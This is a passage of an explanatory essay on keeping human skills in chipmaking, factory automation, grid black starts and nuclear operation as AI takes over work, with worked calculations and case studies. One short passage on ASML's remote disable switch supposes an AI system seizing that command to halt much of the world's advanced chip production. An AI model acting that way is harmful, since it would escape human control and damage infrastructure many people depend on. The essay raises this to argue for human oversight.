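Little is public about where Chinese fabs would get parts or repairs without ASML. Critics of the bill think the fabs could take apart, modify and copy the machines they have. A fab with many machines of the same type could also strip a few for parts to keep the others running.

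Even a complete ban would be an imperfect test. Chinese fabs have had more than two years of warning, enough time to store parts and learn what they could from ASML's engineers. DUV machines are also simpler than EUV machines because they need no exploding tin, so even if the fabs kept them running, EUV machines might still fail without their maker. But a sharp drop in output within a year or two would be strong evidence that well-funded engineers with access to the machines can't quickly replace a maker's know-how. The ban would be a milder version of Lee's story of the vanished chip workers, since the fabs would keep their own staff and could try to hire former ASML employees.

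### An off switch in the Netherlands

ASML may be able to stop its most advanced machines more directly. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company had told the Dutch government it could disable its EUV machines remotely, according to Evertiq's *ASML*. The concern was that China might invade Taiwan, where TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, has most of its fabs. Evertiq points out that ASML might not need to disable them remotely, because the machines can't run without many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay during an invasion.

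A remote command would presumably stop production much faster than withdrawing service, which might take weeks or months to affect a fab's output. Neither would stop AI systems from running on chips already in data centers. The command would work even if every service engineer had forgotten how to diagnose faults, but people would need that skill if anything went wrong when restarting the machines.

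An intruder, whether a person or an AI system, might gain control of the command that disables the machines remotely and use it to stop much of the world's production of advanced chips. ASML would then have to restore the machines, possibly all at once, with a workforce sized for ordinary breakdowns.

### A practiced skill in few hands

For now, dependence on ASML's engineers helps keep this part of AI infrastructure under human control. AI companies can't get more of the most advanced chips without thousands of people who service the machines every day. That daily work preserves the skill without the need for drills, and the year of training produces successors.

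But the skill depends heavily on the decisions of one company. In most trades, many employers would have to automate before people lost the ability to do the work. ASML could change how nearly every EUV engineer diagnoses faults by changing its software and training. Chipmakers would have trouble replacing any skill lost this way, because their staff learn to maintain the machines from ASML. A war, a long strike or a fire at one of the few suppliers could also cut off help to many fabs at once, even if engineers kept their skills.

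The skill is also easier to protect because the trade has one main employer. If ASML required each engineer to diagnose some faults every year without AI, the rule would cover almost everyone in the trade. ASML could also teach the chipmakers' staff more than routine maintenance, though it would lose service revenue and spread knowledge it has commercial reasons to guard.

Export controls might spread the knowledge anyway. Dassen said in October that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the prediction is plausible. If those rivals succeeded, the United States and the Netherlands would lose some of their power over China's chip production, and a second group of people would be able to build and repair the machines.

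## Factories that run without people on site

The fabs that ASML's engineers visit already need few people to move wafers. Samsung and SK hynix, two of the largest makers of memory chips, want AI to run their fabs by 2030. Other manufacturers have for decades advertised factories without workers. The effect of such factories on human skill depends on which workers are gone and what the remaining ones still do.

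### Three claims about an empty factory

A lights-out factory produces for long periods with no workers on site, so it can run in the dark. Companies also use the term loosely. Siemens' *Lights-out factory*, a page for the company's customers, describes "minimal human activity" and "zero human intervention onsite" in the same sentence, though these are different things. It helps to separate three claims:

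- **Nobody works on the production floor.** Technicians may sit in a control room next door and come in when a machine stops.
- **Nobody is on site.** Staff watch from elsewhere and have to travel to the factory if something breaks.
- **The factory needs nobody anywhere.** Machines also do the monitoring, the repairs and the restocking. Cotra's term for this is adequacy.

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and factory controls, has used robots to build robots since at least 2001. Machine Design's *Barely There* reports an estimate that the factory makes 50 robots every 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days, or 1,500 robots in one run. The 30-day limit implies that people eventually have to come in. A FANUC executive thinks the work needed to run untended for that long began in the 1980s.

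The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing, in 2024. Its founder, Lei Jun, said in a video described by New Atlas that machines carry out 100 percent of the "key processes". SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation of the whole production line at 81 percent. Both figures can be true, because Xiaomi decides which processes are key. A few people still supervise and maintain the machines. Reports of the factory's speed also vary. Xiaomi promised a phone every second in its marketing, New Atlas reported one every three seconds, and Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, reported one every six seconds. The ten million phones a year that SlashGear cites would be about one every three seconds, day and night.

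In a modern fab, carriers on overhead rails take boxes of wafers from one machine to the next. According to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), people still maintain the machines, supply parts and look after the building's systems. Process engineers also adjust a machine's settings when its results drift.

| | Nobody on the production floor | Nobody on site | Needs nobody anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
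| FANUC's robot factory | Yes, for up to 30 days | Unclear | No |
| Xiaomi's phone factory | Nearly, during normal running | No | No |
| A modern fab | No, because people service the machines | No | No |

The first claim is the easiest to advertise but the least informative about skill, because a technician in a control room may understand the machines much better than the assembly workers they replaced.

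### Why repair sets the limit

If a factory has 500 machines and each fails once every 2,000 hours on average, one will fail about every four hours (2,000 ÷ 500). A 30-day run of 720 hours would have about 180 failures.

If each repair took three hours, the repairs would add up to 540 hours of work. One technician on duty at all times could do this work and would be busy three-quarters of the time. Covering that post around the clock takes about five people. A factory like this could therefore have an almost empty production floor, but it would still need a technician on site at all times.

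If failures occur at random and nothing is repaired, about 70 percent of the machines would still be running after 30 days (*e*^(−720/2000)). That might be acceptable if each machine worked on its own. But if 20 of them formed a line in which each fed the next, the line would stop after 100 hours on average and have less than a one in a thousand chance of lasting 30 days. This is one reason to automate single processes instead of whole plants. AMT, an American trade association for manufacturing technology, gave manufacturers similar advice in *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021).

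Robots can now do some of this maintenance, mainly jobs with a known procedure. Machine tools have long been able to swap a worn drill bit for a fresh one. In 2024, the American toolmaker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a cart for use in fabs. It replaces worn parts, tightens bolts and cleans chambers on some of the company's etching machines, with a technician in charge. A vacuum leak among dozens of seals is much harder to fix, because somebody has to find it first and may have to take half the machine apart to reach it.

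If robots could eventually handle 90 percent of the 180 failures a month, the other 18 would still need people, an average of one every 40 hours. Each of the five technicians would go from 36 repairs a month to three or four, all of them too difficult for the robots, which is the position Bainbridge's operators were in. The company would also be tempted to keep only two technicians. Each would get more practice, but nobody would be available to cover for illness or a week with many failures.

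### Samsung's and SK hynix's plans for 2030

In January 2024, before the current generation of AI agents, SemiMedia's *Samsung plans to achieve full automation in fabs by 2030* reported that Samsung wanted fabs with no manual work by the end of the decade. Samsung (2026) has since announced that all its manufacturing, including phones and appliances, will move to "AI-driven factories" by 2030, with AI agents for predictive maintenance and repair. This is a weaker promise than an unmanned fab, because an AI-driven factory can still employ thousands of technicians.

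Much of the recent work has gone into data. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, June 2026) describes a platform through which Samsung shares live process data with about 60 partners, most of them equipment suppliers. Suppliers used to send technicians to the fab to examine sensitive machines, but the platform lets them diagnose faults from their own offices. The data also feeds Samsung's AI. Saleem presents the plan for unmanned fabs as a way to weaken Samsung's union, which had just won large bonuses by threatening to strike. Samsung set the 2030 goal two years before that dispute, so the dispute can't be the original reason, though a fab with fewer workers would be harder to stop with a strike.

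The robots are at an earlier stage. Samsung's chip division has formed a robotics team to automate the remaining manual work. ETNews reports that it plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate the technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028. That leaves about two years to meet the 2030 goal. In September, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reported that the first target would probably be preventive maintenance, meaning service before a machine breaks. Samsung is also developing a humanoid robot for precise factory work. Its board watched a 90-minute demonstration in November, and the company will show the robot publicly in January, according to *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (Kim, 2026).

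Preventive maintenance is a sensible job to automate first, because the steps are known and the timing is flexible. It is also how new technicians learn what the inside of a machine looks like when nothing is wrong. If robots take over this work, the next generation of technicians may see the inside of a machine only after it has failed.

In March, SK hynix announced plans for its own "autonomous fab" by 2030. In The Korea Times' *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030* (2026), Doh Seung-yong, the company's head of digital transformation, said demand for AI chips was growing faster than anyone could build fabs, so existing fabs had to produce more. SK hynix is already using part of the system. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026), Doh said AI trained on engineers' judgments had cut processing time by more than half in areas such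 as equipment maintenance and defect analysis. He didn't say whether the engineers could still do the analysis as well without it. By June, its sister company SK Telecom had built a digital twin of SK hynix's fabs, but commercial use would follow in stages, according to Buntz's *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* (2026).

Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* that the two companies are also working with the American memory maker Micron on a common way to charge mobile robots in fabs. Rivals rarely share this sort of work, so they presumably expect to buy a lot of robots. But they are still working out how to charge them, so they are some way from running a fab without people.

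Constant change in the fab may be a bigger obstacle than the robots. In November, SK hynix team leader Kim Jung-hwan said that new equipment and materials arrive with each year's products, so an AI model of a chipmaking process stays accurate for a much shorter time than in other industries. *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* (박, 2026) reports his example of etching, which carves the circuit's shape into the wafer. The result depends on the type and amount of gas, the temperature and the pressure, and the process has at least five stages. Trying only three values of each of these four settings gives 81 combinations per stage and about 3.5 billion (81⁵) across five stages. That is too many to test on real wafers, so SK hynix trains AI to predict the results from a small amount of data.

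This yearly change helps preserve skill because a fab's engineers have to relearn part of their process with each new product, whereas FANUC could perfect a line over decades. The engineers will keep getting that practice as long as AI depends on them to run the experiments and judge the results. SK hynix hopes to have AI help build the models too.

### Moving know-how from Taiwan to Arizona

TSMC's fabs in Arizona show how much in-person training it takes to teach people to run a fab. In April 2021, hundreds of young American engineers began arriving in Taiwan. AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) describes 12 to 18 months of training at a working TSMC plant in Tainan. TSMC also sent employees from Taiwan to Arizona, where they made up about half of the roughly 2,200 staff in late 2024, according to a New York Times report quoted by 9to5Mac. By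 May 2025, the staff had grown to 3,000. Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025) reports that more than half were American hires and most of the others were on temporary assignments to train them.

The first Arizona fab began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after the first trainees reached Taiwan. Construction took up much of that time, so the gap doesn't show how long the training took. Fortune (2024) reported that the fab's early yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

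*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) explains why that figure makes Arizona look better than it is. TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the same process in Taiwan, so the Arizona staff received settings that worked. The early Arizona chips were also small, around 100 square millimeters, while a Taiwanese plant was making Nvidia chips of nearly 800. Large chips are more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has one defect per ten square centimeters, scattered at random, about 90 percent of the small chips will have none, compared with 45 percent of the large ones. Two equally skilled fabs could therefore report very different yields.

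Still, the transfer worked. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that the site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production. TSMC's earlier American fab, WaferTech in Washington State, did worse, taking four years to settle into normal operation after it ran into trouble in the 1990s. The Arizona fab has also had problems. Patel and colleagues describe an outage at an outside supplier of gases that TSMC makes itself in Taiwan. The outage sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

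TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reported in May that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year assignments. If they go home and yields hold up, the American staff will have learned the job, but if TSMC has to keep extending the engineers' stays, the plant still depends on them for much of its knowledge.

Sohail reports in *TSMC Arizona is sending engineers to Taiwan for 3nm and 2nm production* that the company was again sending Arizona staff to Taiwan to learn its newer processes. This training depends on experienced people in Taiwan, where TSMC still has 87 percent of its more than 83,000 employees. If AI took over most of their work, visiting engineers would have fewer people to learn from, and TSMC might transfer the next process by copying software. That would probably be faster, but the new fab's staff would learn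 less.

TSMC's experience in Arizona also suggests how hard it would be to recover if chip workers vanished, as in Lee's story. TSMC needed a year or more of training and over a thousand experienced staff to start one fab there, even though its original fabs were still running and staff could call headquarters for help. Patel and colleagues think restoring advanced chipmaking from nothing would take decades, which is also Lee's guess.

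### Carmakers that brought people back

Two carmakers have moved work from machines back to people, for very different reasons.

To keep its workers skilled, Toyota had some of them do by hand what machines normally did. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had set up about 100 workspaces for this in its Japanese factories. At one plant in Toyota City, workers hammered hot metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran who led the effort, worried that young workers who only fed parts to machines would never learn enough to improve them. The workers used what they learned to change the automated process. Toyota said the crankshaft line became 96 percent shorter within three years and material waste fell by about 10 percent.

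Those are the company's own figures, and other improvements may have contributed to them. Most of Toyota's production stayed automated, but the hand lines are a useful model because they made real parts and led to better machines, which offset some of the lines' cost. Emergency drills rarely offset their cost this way, so they are easy to cut when a company needs to save money.

In early 2018, Tesla was struggling to build enough Model 3 cars at a highly automated factory in California. It removed a complicated network of conveyors and returned some assembly steps to people because the machines didn't work. One robot had kept failing to pick up fiberglass mats that went on top of the battery packs, and Tesla eventually found that the cars didn't need the mats. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in April that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated." In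 June, Tesla added an assembly line in a tent outside, with much more manual work. That line produced about a fifth of the Model 3s in the week when Tesla reached its target of 5,000.

Tesla could return to manual assembly within months because people still knew how to do it. Carmakers everywhere still assembled cars largely by hand, and the parts were a size that people could handle. So though the episode is good evidence that companies can automate too early, it is only weak evidence that they could recover a skill that nobody had practiced for a generation.

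A fab has no such fallback. People could carry boxes of wafers between machines for a while, but nobody can etch a transistor by hand. Without AI, fab engineers can choose a machine's settings, work out why its results have drifted and find the part that has failed. A chipmaker that wanted to copy Toyota could set aside a few machines for engineers to do this work, or have them do the first setup of each new machine before an AI model takes over. The main drawback would be the machine time used, which is expensive while customers are waiting for chips, but the engineers would be more likely to notice when the model is wrong.

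## Restarting a power grid after a total blackout

Every fab and data center depends on a power grid. After a total blackout, operators have to rebuild the grid piece by piece, beginning with the few power plants that can start without outside electricity. Most operators have done this only in drills.

### How a black start works

Most power plants need electricity to start, because pumps have to move water and fuel before the generator turns. Restarting a grid after a total blackout, called a black start, therefore begins at a plant that can start without outside power. This is often a hydroelectric dam, where a battery or small diesel generator supplies enough power to open the gates.

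1. Operators open the circuit breakers around the plant, so that nothing connects by accident, and start the first generator.
2. They energize a line to a second plant that can't start alone. PJM's *System Restoration* (2020), a set of training slides from the largest grid operator in the United States, uses the term "cranking path" for such a route.
3. The second plant uses this power to run its pumps and start. Operators connect customers in small blocks along the way, because generators need a steady demand to run well.
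4. The plants, lines and customers now form an island. Operators build other islands elsewhere in the same way and join them once they are stable.

A mistake at any step can shut down everything operators have restored so far. For example, a long line that carries little power raises the voltage. If operators energize too many lines before they have connected enough customers, the voltage may rise until the generator disconnects to protect itself.

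### Why operators add load in small blocks

A grid's frequency depends on how fast its generators spin. The normal value is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. When operators connect new customers, the extra energy comes at first from the motion of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. It starts to fall at this rate:

rate of fall = *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

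Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the added load, and *S* is the total capacity of the running generators. The inertia constant, *H*, is how many seconds the generators could supply their full rated power from their motion alone.

If operators connect 5 megawatts (MW) of load to an island with 100 MW of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency starts falling at 60 × 5 / (2 × 4 × 100), or about 0.4 hertz per second. Governors, the devices that control the turbines, then let in more water or steam. At a typical setting of 5 percent droop, a governor raises a turbine from zero to full power as the frequency falls by 5 percent, or 3 hertz. The new load is a twentieth of full power, so the frequency settles a twentieth of 3 hertz, or 0.15 hertz, below normal. It first dips lower because turbines take a few seconds to respond. Operators then adjust the governors to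 bring the frequency back to 60 hertz and add the next block of load.

If the operators added 50 MW at once, the frequency would start to fall ten times as fast, by 3.75 hertz per second. In less than 0.2 seconds it would reach 59.3 hertz, around where relays start cutting off customers. In about 0.6 seconds it would reach 57.8 hertz, where generators in the eastern United States may disconnect immediately. Few turbines can respond that quickly, so the island would probably collapse and the operators would have to start again.

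A common rule limits each block of load to about 5 percent of the generating capacity running. Judging the size of a block takes experience, because refrigerators and air conditioners all start at once when power returns after hours without it. A block that normally draws 5 MW might briefly draw 10 or more.

Restoring load in small blocks is slow. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load in its 2025 blackout, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. A single 100 MW island growing by 5 percent at a time would need 114 steps to reach that size, or nine and a half hours at five minutes a step. This is one reason to build several islands at once.

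Operators can join two islands only when their voltages and frequencies are close and their cycles line up as the breaker closes. If one island runs at 60 hertz and the other at 60.1, they drift in and out of step every ten seconds. An operator who wants to close the breaker within 10 degrees of perfect alignment then has just over half a second. Relays usually block a badly timed attempt, but somebody still has to bring the islands' voltages and frequencies close enough to connect them. PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a student guide, covers this task and the reserves an island needs in case a generator fails.

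### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed at 12:33 p.m., cutting power to more than 50 million people. The collapse took less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel attributed a rapid rise in voltage to many interacting factors. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected, which raised it further and caused more generators to disconnect.

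Operators across Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, which could have helped, but staff had to connect them by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32 and that operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel wants these coils to be controlled automatically, which is sensible because no amount of training would let people manage a collapse this fast.

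The restart took hours, so people had time to make decisions. Most of the times below come from the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025).

| Spanish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | France supplies voltage to the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Morocco supplies voltage to southern Spain |
| 13:07 | The first customers, in Irún, get 31 MW |
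| 14:34 | The Moroccan supply disconnects, and the southern island later has to restart |
| 14:46 | All nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
| 17:49 | The Duero and Basque islands join |
| 18:36 | Spain energizes a first line to Portugal |
| 19:53 | The Catalan and Basque islands join |
| 00:22 | Portugal finishes restoring its grid |
| About 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission substations have power |
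| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

Spain's restart plan relied on hydroelectric plants in several regions and on power from its neighbors. The neighbors' power arrived first, 11 minutes after the collapse. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, explains in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that the links to France and Morocco had disconnected in time to keep those grids running, which sped up the restart.

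The black starts went worse. Power Magazine reports that attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to energize those regions from neighboring ones. The Spanish committee found that several plants legally required to start without outside power couldn't do so stably and joined the system only after power had arrived from elsewhere.

Portugal had no such early help. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), it began with two black-start plants and got support from Spain later. The Portuguese research institute INESC TEC names the plants as Castelo de Bode and Tapada do Outeiro, and says that operators gradually reconnected small loads around each one. According to SEP, an association of Polish electrical engineers, the islands around the two plants formed at 16:11 and 17:26, the first more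 than three and a half hours after the blackout. The rest of the restoration took less than six hours after the line from Spain came on.

Several Spanish distribution companies, which deliver power from the main grid to customers, couldn't operate some of their substations remotely. They had to send staff to switch the equipment by hand, which slowed the recovery. Control centers also had trouble contacting these crews, and the national control center had trouble contacting some of the distribution companies.

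None of this proves that Spanish operators had lost their skills. The investigators mention plants that were hard to start and solar generation that operators could neither see nor control, which made small islands unstable. Even a well-trained crew can fail because of either problem. The Government of Spain's report also notes that experts in Spain and abroad praised the speed of the recovery. But restarting from neighboring grids that still had power worked much better than starting plants without outside power. If the blackout had also taken down France, Spain would have had to rely entirely on plants starting without outside power.

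### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews restored power by hand after an attack on the grid's control systems. On December 23, 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway explain in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) that the hackers also wiped computers and corrupted devices that carried commands to the substations. Even after the companies removed the intruders, they couldn't simply close the breakers from the control room.

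The utilities sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in March 2016 that workers still had to operate breakers manually more than two months later. She also reported experts' concern that many American control systems lacked a manual backup, which could make recovery from a similar attack harder.

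The crews had an easier job than a black start because Ukraine's high-voltage grid was still running. They could reconnect customers to it without worrying about overloading a small, isolated section. But they still needed breakers that a person could operate on site, and enough people who knew how. A company that removes local controls from its substations, or keeps too few crews to reach them, loses the ability to restore power this way, whether or not it uses AI.

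With remote control, a company also needs fewer people on an ordinary day. Suppose it has 60 substations and ten crews, and each visit takes an hour including the drive. The crews could visit every substation in six hours. If the company cut back to two crews because remote control almost always worked, the same round would take 30 hours, even if every worker was as skilled as before.

### Keeping a rare skill alive

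Severe blackouts are rare, so grid operators have to get most of their practice from drills. ENTSO-E's panel called the Iberian blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada, sets minimum amounts of training and testing.

| Who or what | Minimum under NERC's restoration standards |
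|---|---|
| Control room operators | Restoration training every year |
| Field workers with unusual switching tasks in a restart | Two hours of training every two years |
| Staff who start black-start plants | Two hours of training every two years |
| Black-start plants | A test every three years |
| Regional coordinators, who oversee several grid companies | Two drills or simulations a year |

Control room operators also need a NERC certificate, which lasts three years. NERC has long required 140 to 200 hours of continuing education to renew it, depending on the job, including 30 hours of simulations. That is about ten hours of simulation a year, not all of it about blackouts. A field worker who got only the minimum restoration training would have 30 hours of it in a 30-year career.

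These hours seem low, given how much accuracy people can lose after a few months without practice. Grid operators have some advantages over the people in skill-decay studies, because they control frequency and voltage every day and have a written plan to follow. But they will probably first lose the restart skills they don't use in ordinary work, such as keeping a small, isolated section of the grid stable.

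Companies also have to keep their plans up to date, since an outdated phone number can delay a restart, just as a forgotten procedure can. PJM's restoration manual includes a guide to restoration drills and rules for testing communications (PJM, 2024). The revision that took effect in June changed "should" to "shall" in a section on coordination before an event and clarified which members must supply contact details (PJM, 2026).

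The failed starts in Spain suggest that passing a test may not be enough. Tests under NERC's standard check whether a plant can start without help from the grid and energize the equipment next to it. ENTSO-E's panel wants European plants to also run an island with realistic loads, such as pumps and batteries, every three years. Holding frequency steady as customers connect is much harder than starting, so a plant that does well on NERC's test could still do badly on the panel's. The panel also wants grid operators, distribution companies and major plants to train together every three years, partly so that everyone knows who controls an island's frequency, because two plants that both try to control it can work against each other.

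### What AI does in control rooms

Control rooms automated part of their work long before current AI systems existed. Software adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds to match demand, and relays cut off faulty lines without human approval. These systems follow rules that engineers wrote. Most of the AI tools that grid operators have announced since 2025 give advice or handle paperwork.

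In July 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that California's grid operator was preparing to try Genie, a generative AI program that analyzes reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been going through by hand. In January 2026, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, announced that it was working with Microsoft on AI tools for planning and operations, but neither project put an AI in control of circuit breakers.

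Research projects have gone further. In 2024, the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory described eGridGPT, a control room assistant that suggests actions, tests them on a simulated grid and leaves the decision to the operator. The French grid operator RTE has run contests in which AI agents control a simulated grid by themselves. Its 2021 contest also scored the agents on how well they warned a human operator before running into trouble. Such a warning, if it came early enough, would give operators the time to prepare that Bainbridge found they lacked.

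Regulators expect people to stay in charge. NERC's standards require a certified operator at each position that controls the grid in real time, and a 2024 NERC white paper treats AI as support for operators. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in other countries warned, in guidance on AI in industrial control, that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee and override it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements until as late as December 2027.

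Only the American guidance deals directly with operators' skill. The other rules require a person with the authority to reject the AI's suggestions, but an operator could meet them while accepting nearly every one. After some years, she might still be able to spot an absurd suggestion but not work out a good one herself. That might rarely matter in ordinary operation, but during a restart she may have to plan the next step with half her instruments not working.

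### Where AI could improve a restart

AI could also give operators far more practice than they get now. Preparing a good drill takes experts days, and companies have to take operators off shift to attend. An AI simulator could generate a different blackout each time, play plant managers and neighboring companies on the phone, and explain afterward why an island collapsed. Two hours a month would give each operator 24 hours of restart practice a year, compared with about ten hours of required simulation on all topics.

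AI could also improve the restart plans. Ten plants can start in 3,628,800 orders, and the best order changes if a line is down or a reservoir is low. Planners already use software to compare some of these options. With a faster program, they could prepare plans for hundreds of situations in advance, including ones in which the usual black-start plant fails. Operators could print the plans and follow them with every computer off, so this help would not make them dependent on AI.

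However, a simulator is only as accurate as its model of the grid. According to Power Magazine's account of the Iberian blackout, protection settings at many plants differed from the requirements, so a simulation based on the official rules would have mispredicted when those plants would disconnect. NESO, Britain's grid operator, reports that it has asked outside auditors to check the model it uses to assess black-start performance, and that one of their reports made seven key recommendations. AI can't fix wrong data about a plant that nobody has tested. It might even make operators overconfident, since they could succeed in many simulated restarts that all contain the same error.

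Operators would be most tempted to use an AI planner during a real blackout. If a cranking path were blocked, the planner might find another in seconds, while a tired operator would have to search through diagrams. Every hour saved matters when hospitals are running on generators, so it would be hard to justify not using the planner just to protect people's skills. Companies can instead use it in real emergencies and switch it off in some drills. They would have to keep running those drills even after the planner became better than any of their staff, when the drills would seem most like a waste of time.

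### When the AI is in the dark too

An AI tool may be unavailable during a restart. If the model runs in a distant data center, the control room can reach it only if the telephone exchanges and fiber equipment along the way have power. Many mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours. In the Iberian blackout, the national grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and generators failed. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup communications, independent of public networks, and the Spanish committee suggests satellite phones.

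Powering the AI itself is the easier problem. A server that runs a capable open-weight model might draw about 10 kilowatts, which a control center's backup generator could supply. A company could keep such a server on site and update it a few times a year. If the blackout covered only one region, the control center could also use a satellite link to reach a data center outside that region.

Getting information to the AI would be harder. It would normally rely on thousands of measurements from substations, and many of these would be missing or out of date. The operators in Spain lacked clear data on small solar plants, and an AI would have lacked it too. Much of the remaining information would come from workers phoning in to report which breakers are open. Someone would have to know enough to ask them the right questions and notice when an answer makes no sense.

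A cyberattack would make a local copy of an AI planner less useful. The hackers in Ukraine wiped operators' computers and disrupted backup power at the control centers, and the server running the planner would be an obvious target. Even if it survived, operators would have to decide whether to trust it before they had time to examine it. They would face a similar decision if they had cut the power because of something an AI system had done.

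The data centers that run AI would probably have to wait for grid power. Operators restore power early to nuclear plants' safety equipment and to other power stations, and they need small loads they can add in steps. A large AI data center can draw 100 MW, as much as all the generators in the example island could supply. It would have to run on its own diesel generators, or shut down, until operators had restored enough of the grid to supply it.

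## Licensed operators and reactors that run themselves

Technology companies want nuclear reactors to power their data centers, and some developers are designing small reactors that could run with nobody on site. American law requires the operators of today's reactors to practice for emergencies far more than grid operators must. Newer rules drop much of that requirement for reactors that can stay safe without human help.

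### What reactor operators do

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, and the plant uses the heat to make steam and then electricity. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain going. Large reactors usually run at full power for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so most shifts are quiet. Operators watch the instruments, test backup equipment and direct the workers who open valves and start pumps around the plant.

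If something goes wrong, the control rods usually drop in automatically and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The operators then check that every rod went in, that water is still flowing over the fuel and that the plant still has electricity. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so they have to keep cooling it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the fuel melted.

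After that accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, set minimum crews in a 1983 rule known as 10 CFR 50.54(m).

| Plant | Senior operators per shift | Operators per shift |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, shut down | 1 | 1 |
| One reactor, running | 2 | 2 |
| Two reactors, both running from one control room | 2 | 3 |
| Two reactors, both running from separate control rooms | 3 | 4 |

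Senior operators can direct other operators. While a reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room and a second licensed person at the controls. Filling four posts around the clock takes about 20 people, allowing for training and leave.

### How operators keep their licenses

New operators typically train for 18 months to two years in classrooms, on a simulator and in the plant. They then take a written exam and an operating test. A license lasts up to six years and covers only one plant.

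eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, sets out what operators must do to stay qualified. They have to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Someone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before taking the controls again. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and a written exam as part of a training cycle of up to two years.

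Under the standard program, operators practice handling a coolant leak and a loss of electrical power every year, and the failure of an automatic control system at least once every two years. A plant can replace this list with its own program, based on an analysis of the job, if the NRC approves.

Crews commonly spend about one week in six training, or nearly 350 hours a year. If a third of that is on the simulator, each operator gets about 115 simulator hours a year, more than ten times the minimum for American grid operators.

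Regulators took time to trust simulators. According to the Federal Register (2001), the NRC held before 1987 that simulator experience wasn't necessarily equivalent to experience at a real plant. Few plants then had a simulator built to match their own control room. Most now do, and operators can rehearse accidents that they couldn't safely practice in a working reactor.

### Why a small reactor may cool itself

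The heat that remains after shutdown, called decay heat, comes from radioactive material that the chain reaction has left in the fuel. A common approximation is:

share of full power = 0.062 × (*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2))

Here *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. The table is for a reactor that ran for a year. All figures are for heat, and a typical plant produces about three times as much heat as electricity.

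| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | 3,000 MW reactor | 10 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 6% | 180 MW | 0.6 MW |
| One hour | 1% | 30 MW | 0.1 MW |
| One day | 0.4% | 13 MW | 0.04 MW |
| One week | 0.2% | 7 MW | 0.02 MW |

Thirty megawatts of heat can boil away about 48 metric tons of water an hour, so a large reactor needs a dependable supply of cooling water for days. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. A tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

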